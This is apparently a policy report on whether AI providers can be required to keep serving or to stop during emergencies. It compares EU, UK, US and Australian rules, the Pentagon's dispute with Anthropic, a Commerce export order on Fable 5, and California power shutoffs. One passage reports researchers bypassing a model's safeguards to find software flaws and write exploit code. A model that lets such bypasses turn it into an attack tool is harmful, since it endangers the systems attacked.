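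The directive covers cloud companies but doesn't mention AI providers. It defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a large, shared pool of computing resources, which arguably includes selling access to a model through an API. If it does, a 2024 regulation would require a report whenever the service was completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Claude's main incident on 3 September 2026 lasted two hours and 50 minutes, long enough to require a report if the service was completely unavailable throughout.

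If the same provider had run short of capacity, neither directive would have prohibited it from cutting off a hospital to keep an advertising agency online.

### Lists of critical suppliers

Financial regulators go further, because they can oversee the technology companies that banks rely on. In the EU, they do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that supplies a financial firm with cloud computing, software or data analytics counts as a technology supplier. An AI provider selling to a bank almost certainly does too, but the EU's financial supervisors directly oversee only the suppliers they designate as critical.

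The supervisors began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then weighed four things:

- how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services
- how important its customers are to the financial system
- how far those customers rely on it for critical work
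- how hard it would be to replace

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data-centre and network companies and suppliers of specialist financial technology. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

Britain has a similar scheme. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* justifies it on the grounds that one supplier's failure could hit many firms at once. The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

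Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft develop models, but they are listed for their cloud businesses. The selection method may partly explain this. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure would normally record Microsoft as its supplier, so its dependence on the model is counted as dependence on the cloud.

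That may change in Britain. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of that year. In *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), Linklaters expects further designations on a rolling basis.

A designated company in Britain must run scenario tests, assess its own resilience and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. It must also plan for an orderly end to any important service it stops providing, which is a weak form of rule on withdrawing service.

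Under DORA, the supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. This threat would worry a cloud company with many banks as customers, but it would be little use in a crisis, when stopping the service would hurt the banks more than the supplier.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The list also includes AI that sorts emergency calls or decides which emergency patients doctors see first.

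The Act mainly concerns AI that works badly. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. An AI model that a water company needed to run its pumps might therefore fall outside the category, although its failure would do more damage. One of the Act's definitions of a serious incident requires a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, so an outage that ended after three hours would probably not count unless it had also injured someone.

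But the Act does contain a stand-down duty. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to stop it, and an organisation must stop using such a system if there is reason to think the system endangers health or safety.

European hospitals and utilities will have to wait for these protections. An amendment postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

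### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain's main law on the security of essential services dates from 2018 and covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services, including cloud computing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend it to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says the existing rules cover power cuts, equipment failure and human error as well as hacking, so they would also apply to a provider that broke its own service with a bad update.

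The bill would also let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services. The government's example is a company that provided pathology services, such as blood tests, to the National Health Service. A cyberattack on it in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. An AI developer whose model many hospitals used could also be designated. It would then have to protect its systems and report incidents, but the bill would not entitle any hospital to its service.

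Providers would have 24 hours to send a first report of an incident and 72 hours to send a fuller one. After the fuller report, cloud, IT management and data-centre companies would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what had happened, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A hospital would need to know within minutes, so this notice would mostly help it understand the failure afterwards.

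In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own systems, and promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government proposed an amendment meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

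Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even on that reading, the clause gives nothing to the companies' customers.

Others think the bill is too weak. In November, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen its scope and give regulators enough money and staff to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). As of early December the bill is not yet law, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December. Most of its main duties also need further regulations, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government's timetable for putting the bill into effect runs into 2029.

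### American sectors and a voluntary accord

The United States sorts its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, communications and information technology. AI has no sector of its own. Belonging to a sector mostly means receiving government advice and information, while binding duties come from separate laws for particular industries, such as electricity.

In 2013 President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to list the companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects on a region or the country. The order barred the department from listing commercial IT products or consumer IT services. That seems to exclude chatbots, though nobody outside government can check because the list is not public.

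The main new duty is to report attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report a major cyber incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA expected to finish the detailed rule in September 2026 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and the review was still going on as of 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

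Crowell & Moring's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule* (2026) explains that CIRCIA applies to certain organisations in the critical sectors. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered companies that sell IT services to the federal government, which would probably include several AI developers. But the law covers intrusions, not outages in general, so Microsoft would not have had to report its Copilot failure of 11 June, which its own update caused.

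The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of these called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could in principle cover outages, but Reuters reports no commitment by any company to keep serving anyone. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds run many of the leading models, are not among the six.

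### Emergency calls and disaster roaming

American telephone companies have much more specific duties. In June 2012 a violent windstorm cut or damaged connections to 77 emergency call centres in six states, partly because backup generators at telephone exchanges failed to start. The FCC responded with rules for the companies that connect 911 calls. Every year each company must certify that it has taken reasonable measures in three areas:

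- **Circuits:** a single cut cable should not isolate a call centre.
- **Power:** an exchange that directly serves a call centre should have at least 24 hours of backup power, or 72 hours if it also routes the calls.
- **Monitoring:** the company should be able to watch its network from more than one place.

A company that falls short can certify that it has taken equally effective alternative measures. When an outage could affect 911, the company must also alert the call centres within 30 minutes of discovering the outage. During San Francisco's blackout, by contrast, dispatchers had to call Waymo.

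Mobile companies must carry 911 calls from any compatible phone in range, even one with no paid service plan. The duty can extend to people who are not customers because it covers only a short, free call to one number.

When a disaster such as a hurricane knocks out a wireless company's network, the FCC's disaster roaming rules require its rivals to carry its customers' calls where that is technically feasible and doesn't harm service to their own customers. The companies must agree on terms and test the arrangement in advance. The large carriers had a voluntary version from 2016, and the FCC made it mandatory in 2022.

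A similar rule for AI would require providers to take on a failed rival's emergency customers. Phones follow common technical standards, but two AI models can give different answers to the same medical question, so the hospital or its software supplier would have to test the second model in advance. The second provider would also need enough spare capacity, which might not have existed on 3 September 2026, when three services failed on the same morning.

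### The Optus failure

Australian telephone companies must carry calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number, at all times. On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus, the country's second-largest telephone company, disrupted these calls for about 13 hours in three states and the Northern Territory. Ordinary calls still worked, but 75% of Triple Zero calls on the network failed, according to Canstar's *Optus in court for Triple Zero outage*.

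Ordinary calls still worked, which probably made things worse. When a phone finds no signal from its own network, it can usually place an emergency call through a rival's. Optus's towers were still on the air, so nothing triggered the switch on many phones. Customers had no warning either, because their phones seemed fine until they dialled 000.

Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* reports more than 450 failed calls and links the outage to two deaths, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* links it to four. Optus did not know the full extent of the failure until 3:40 pm the next day and told the public at 5:30 pm, after the outage had ended, according to News Sniffer's *Months before triple zero failure*. Earlier that year, the company had resisted a new rule requiring telephone companies to share live information about such outages with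 emergency services.

In July 2026 the Australian regulator took Optus to the Federal Court over the company's second failure to connect emergency calls. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls through to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, although the court could order far less. After the first failure, a national outage in November 2023, Optus and related companies paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

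Australia also tightened its oversight by creating the Triple Zero Custodian, an official who monitors the emergency call system and can ask the regulator to issue binding directions to a telephone company. The Custodian first made such a request in November 2025, and the regulator then issued a direction to Optus, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026).

An older Australian rule may be the most useful one for AI. After a significant outage, a phone company must check on the welfare of people whose emergency calls failed, as ACMA explains. An AI provider usually doesn't know which patients a hospital's requests concern, but it could tell the hospital which requests failed and when. The hospital could then check on those patients, and researchers would start to learn whether AI outages hurt people.

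### How the regimes compare

Of the rules in this table, only the telephone rules contain a duty to serve. The entries for the British bill show what it would require once in force.

| Regime | Duty to serve | Equal treatment | Continuity duty | Withdrawal rule | Priority scheme | Stand-down duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU resilience directive | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIS2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
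| DORA | No | No | Yes | Partly, through contracts | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| UK critical third parties | No | No | Yes | Partly, an exit plan | No | No |
| UK bill | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| US incident reporting law | No | No | Reports only | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| US telephone rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Landlines | Repairs and some calls | No |
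| Australian emergency call rules | Emergency calls | No | Yes | No | No | No |

### Duties that arrive by contract

An AI provider that no regulator has designated may still have to meet some of these requirements because its customers need it to. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) stresses that British banks keep their own duties even when regulators oversee their supplier directly. They must understand what they depend on, test how they would cope without it, and check that their contracts let them leave safely.

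If a bank uses an AI service for critical work, DORA requires the contract to set service levels, make the provider test its contingency plans, and give the bank a right to inspect. The contract must also require the provider to keep serving the bank for a transition period while the bank moves to another supplier. This transition period is the closest thing in any of these laws to a withdrawal rule for an AI provider. A provider can refuse to sign, but then the bank may not use it for that work.

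American hospitals face a weaker version of these duties. To take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, a hospital must have an emergency plan and generally test it twice a year. A supplier that handles patient records must sign a contract about them and have its own contingency plan. That plan covers the records but not the supplier's wider service, so an AI provider could restore every file after a flood, as the rules require, and still take a week to start answering questions again.

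Contractual protection also weakens along the supply chain. Suppose a software company promises a bank 99.9% uptime for its AI tool, which allows about two hours of downtime in 90 days. If the tool had relied only on Anthropic's API in the 90 days before early September 2026, it would have been down for nearly 11 hours. The software company would have broken its promise to the bank and might have been able to claim from Anthropic only what its contract with Anthropic provided.

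The usual remedy for an outage is a credit on the next bill. A clinic that pays $2,000 a month and gets 10% back after a bad outage receives $200, regardless of any harm to its patients. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a small clinic usually accepts the standard ones, which often excuse failures outside the provider's control. A law could set minimum terms for essential customers, including notice, a transition period and a tested recovery time, so that small clinics would not have to negotiate for them.

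The same terms would also have to bind the companies that supply the provider's computing power.

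## Can a government order an AI company to serve, or to stop?

A bank's contract can require an AI provider to keep serving it for months while the bank finds another supplier, but a government order can end that service the same evening. In February 2026 the US government threatened to make Anthropic supply its Claude models to the military without the company's usual limits. In June it barred foreigners from using two of those models. These disputes are the best evidence so far of how emergency powers affect an AI company, though neither involved a flood or a blackout.

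### The power to go first

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Its strongest powers are in Title I. Under the priority power, a company must perform contracts the president considers necessary for defence before any others. The president may also require a company to accept such a contract if it is able to perform it. Under the allocation power, the president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, in what amounts and on what conditions.

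The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the priority power, including to buy software and IT services. It has made little use of the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. The Trump and Biden administrations both used the Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

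The Act defines "national defence" to include emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, so the government could probably place a priority order for AI services on behalf of hospitals after a hurricane.

A military order could also leave those hospitals with less computing power. The provider in the earlier example had 600 units left to meet demand for 1,100. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for another 200 units, the provider would have 400 for everyone else. Under equal shares, a hospital would get 36% of what it asked for instead of 55%. The Act protects a company from damages for failures that result from obeying an order, so the hospital probably could not recover its losses. Priority orders therefore work best alongside a list that already ranks hospitals.

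The main powers of the Defense Production Act lapse unless Congress renews them. The extension in force in February 2026 ran through September, and in October the Trump administration announced plans to use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

### First place, fewer limits or a new model

How much the Act allows depends on what the government asks for. The simplest demand is that the provider sell the government the same service as everyone else but answer its requests first. Rozenshtein regards the government's power to require this as well established.

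The case is harder if the government demands Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contracts. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government would be asking for a new product.

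The Act's regulations give Anthropic some support. A company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Federal agencies have taken the wider view that they can compel companies to supply products those companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government in this second case.

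The most extreme demand is that the company remove the safeguards from the contract and also retrain the model to remove them from its behaviour. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best argument is that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology, but the Supreme Court has become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws.

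In a comparable case, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI relied on an older, more general law. A retraining order would also raise a free speech question that the courts have not settled, since it might force the company to express values it rejects.

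A crisis duty would mostly need only the power to put some customers ahead of others. A hospital treating flood victims, for example, needs the ordinary service before other customers get it. The main exception is a misuse filter that blocks a hospital's security staff during a cyberattack, because relaxing it means changing the terms of service. A provider could agree in advance to relax certain filters for verified defenders, which would avoid a dispute about the president's powers during the attack.

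### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that kill without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the phrase.

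Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other. Claude was then the only model in the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now".

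Hegseth's general reason was that no company should dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. The Pentagon also feared, much as a hospital would, that a supplier might withdraw a tool in the middle of an emergency. The military had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials said that Anthropic had afterwards questioned this use, and one wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Amodei denied raising such concerns and said the company's limits had never got in the way of an operation.

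Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose the label over the Act. He made the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

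Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. S&P Global reported that at a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March, government lawyers conceded they had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though an audit was under way. Anthropic's lawyer said the label could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars.

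Judge Rita Lin set aside that designation on 27 August. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the risk did not depend on a bad motive, since the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a copy of its model that was already installed. But the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic decides through training how each new version behaves.

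Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists acts such as sabotage, and she did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her argument also holds outside military contracts. The Pentagon had good reason to leave a supplier whose terms it could not accept, and the 180 days gave it time to do so. But the label also bars contractors from using Claude in the Pentagon's systems, so a supplier can lose business by being open about its limits. Before they depend on a provider, hospitals and armies need to know what it will refuse to do.

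Both rulings stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, noting that it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

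### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two new models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

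The order took effect immediately. According to some media reports, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, but Tech Jacks Solutions notes that officials have not confirmed this. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's other models kept working, and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The suspension still caused some trouble for businesses that had built Fable into their products, especially if their software moved to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for hidden links to the two models and to check whether a substitute needed new validation. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it. The same order against a model that hospitals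 had used for a year could do much more harm.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a group linked to China, but cites only anonymous sources for this.

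Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new launches by all leading AI companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". It later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

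Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests do not settle the question. But the tests are specific enough for other researchers to check, while customers could not verify anything in the letter.

Commerce restored access in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were over 100 of these companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Those organisations were the most likely to need the model in an emergency, and an exemption in the original order would have spared them the two weeks without it.

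Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. No customer could plan for the second condition.

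### Did Commerce have the power?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

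The letter cited a law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using such grounds against foreigners everywhere. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power.

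Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly concludes that Commerce probably went beyond its authority. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but under the export rules, the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

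Few people could challenge the letter before it did harm. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

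At the government's request and without an order, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Customers who lose access because of a request have no order to challenge. A company can refuse a request, but Kessler told legislators that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

### Power plants, telephone lines and steel mills

Congress long ago gave the government narrower emergency powers over electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a company to generate or deliver electricity during a war or a shortage, with or without notice. In February 2021 the Department of Energy used this power to let Texas power stations exceed their pollution limits while the grid was failing. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the department can renew it.

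The department has also used the power to stop a plant closure. Consumers Energy planned to shut its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025, but eight days earlier the department ordered the company to keep it available. The chair of Michigan's utility regulator said there was no emergency, but the department renewed the 90-day order when it expired, and then again.

Keeping the plant open had cost about $80 million by the end of September 2025, net of what its electricity earned. Federal regulators let the company recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest. This last-minute withdrawal rule protected the company from the loss but surprised customers, and the renewals show how easily a temporary order can be prolonged.

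The president has separate powers over communications under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. In a proclaimed war, disaster or other national emergency, the president can close radio stations or put them under government control. For wire networks, which include telephone lines, the president must proclaim a war or the threat of one, and the power expires no later than six months after that war or threat ends. The government must pay just compensation to owners whose equipment it uses. An owner who thinks the president's offer is too low can take 75% of it and sue for more.

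It is doubtful that the wire power covers an AI company. Customers reach the company over wires, but it sells answers rather than carrying messages between people. A president might still argue that a data centre connected to the internet is a facility for wire communication. No court appears to have decided the question.

A president has much less room to act without a suitable statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep an impending strike from stopping production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer.

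Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from Congress or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest with Congress's approval and weakest against its wishes.

At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers avoided that route because it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let the power lapse in 1953. The Court also doubted that owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, so a company that complies with an invalid order and waits for payment might never get it.

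Under the ruling, a president cannot take over an AI provider's data centre just because it would be useful in a crisis. Officials need a statute that authorises the action. Commerce claimed in June to have one, so its case depends on whether the export laws cover answers from a model. The bill on remote access is weaker evidence against Commerce than the 1947 decision was against Truman, because Congress has not rejected the bill.

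### Who decides, and who pays

| Power | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President, through departments | Until the company fills the order or the government withdraws it | Courts, probably after the company starts complying | The contract price |
| Supply chain label under the 2018 law | Head of the department | No fixed end | D.C. Circuit only | None |
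| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Until Commerce lifts it | Very limited | None |
| Electricity orders, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Up to 90 days at a time where environmental rules conflict | Request to reconsider, then an appeals court | Agreed terms, or terms a regulator sets |
| Communications powers, section 706 | President, after a proclamation | Wire powers end within six months of the war or threat ending | Lawsuit over the amount owed | Just compensation |

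Companies receive some payment under the orders to serve, but none under the label or the export letter. That makes some sense, because a government that commandeers a service is taking something of value, while one that stops a dangerous product is preventing harm. But the June order stopped the service for everyone, including customers Commerce had no reason to fear. Anthropic lost sales, and its customers bore the cost of switching.

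Even in the Defense Production Act cases, a court would probably rule only after the company had begun to obey. Refusing can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask for an emergency ruling, which can come within days. A hospital that loses service because of such an order might not be a party to the case.

### Rules written before the emergency

A legislature that writes a duty before a crisis has time to hear from hospitals, providers and local governments. Providers can add the cost of spare capacity to their prices, and hospitals can plan and practise for the notice period the law gives them. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and Mythos the same evening they were told.

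Orders are quicker and can deal with a danger nobody foresaw. A law from 2024 could hardly have specified what to do about Fable. Advance notice can also make things worse, since attackers who learned that a model would be withdrawn in three days could use it until then. So a good law would still let officials act at once when the danger is immediate, but would require any order to come with, at a minimum, written reasons, an end date, a quick appeal to a court, and an exemption for hospitals and other listed users unless they are the source of the danger.

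The Campbell plant case suggests that an order's end date needs protection too. If the same official can renew the order every 90 days, it may never end, so someone independent should approve any renewal.

The law would also have to deal with conflicts between a duty to serve and an order to stop. If a European bank had been using Fable, for example, the June order would have made it illegal for Anthropic to honour the transition period in the bank's contract. A continuity duty should excuse a provider that obeys a valid order to stop, but the bank would still lose access to the model.

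Some European legislators called the June order a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Building that would take years. In the meantime, a European hospital could download the weights of an open model, run the model on its own machines and practise using it. The answers might be somewhat worse, but officials in Washington could not switch the copy off.

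## When should a provider be allowed to switch a service off?

An AI provider can stop its own service without a government order, and sometimes it should. In a crisis, its duty to keep the service running can conflict with its duty to stop it, and either choice can harm patients in a flooded hospital.

Suppose clinicians at a hospital search patient records 100 times an hour. Each search takes five minutes with a tool like Duke's Scout and eight without it, which is roughly the saving the Scout trial found. If the provider switches the tool off, the hospital loses 300 minutes of staff time an hour, equal to the work of five clinicians. If the provider leaves it on with a fault that makes one answer in 50 wrong, staff get two wrong answers an hour. The provider may know the error rate, but only the hospital knows whether it can spare five clinicians.

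### Reasons for stopping

A dangerous fault, such as an update that makes the model misread doses, mainly threatens the hospital's own patients. The provider should usually warn the hospital and let it decide whether to keep using the service, because a ward with enough staff may be able to check every answer. A warning is not enough when the wrong answers look right and nobody has time to check them.

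A security breach gives the provider a better case for switching the service off before explaining why. Intruders could read patient records or change the service's answers, and the provider may not know for hours which customers they have reached.

Attackers can also misuse a model that works properly, for example to break into hospital networks during the flood. Their victims may have no connection with the provider, so no customer can decide on their behalf. But the provider can usually close the attackers' accounts and leave other accounts open. It needs to cut off everyone only when it can't tell attackers from other users, much as Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in June.

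A disaster can also make a sound model unreliable. Software trained to detect infections in ordinary patients may give wrong results for people who have spent a day in cold floodwater. Nurses will probably notice before the provider does, so the hospital itself should be able to turn off just the infection alert.

Retiring an old model is the weakest reason to switch a service off during a crisis, because the model is no more dangerous than it was the day before. The provider can nearly always wait until the crisis has passed.

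### Power cuts in fire weather

California's electricity companies have faced a similar choice for years. Strong, dry winds can break power lines or blow branches into them, and the sparks can start fires that spread faster than people can escape. In November 2018 a worn hook on a PG&E transmission line broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. When forecasters expect such winds, utilities now cut the power in advance and restore it after inspecting the lines. Regulators call this a public safety power shutoff.

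A utility has reason to shut off power too readily. California courts can make it pay for a fire its lines start even if it was not careless, but the Gantner ruling protected PG&E from a customer's lawsuit over the 2019 shutoffs. AI providers may have a similar incentive, since a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, while an outage usually costs them only a credit on the customer's next bill.

The state utilities commission therefore regulates how companies carry out a shutoff. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Deenergization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) set out six notices:

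1. Two to three days ahead, the utility warns emergency services and other priority contacts.
2. One to two days ahead, it warns everyone else who may lose power.
3. One to four hours ahead, if possible, it warns them all again.
4. It tells them when the power goes off.
5. It tells them just before it starts restoring power.
6. It tells them when the power is back.

The early warning now also goes to emergency hospitals, water agencies and communications companies, according to PG&E (2026). Households that need electricity for medical equipment can join the Medical Baseline programme, and utilities must report how many of these customers they tried to reach and how many they reached.

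### What went wrong in October 2019

The rules were four months old when PG&E cut power to much of northern California twice in one month. ABC30's *PG&E, 2 other California companies fined millions of dollars for power shutoffs* reports that one of these shutoffs left nearly two million people without electricity. PG&E gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, or to 1,100 Medical Baseline customers, according to CBS News. Its online outage maps were wrong, and emergency agencies could not get into the websites meant to give them data.

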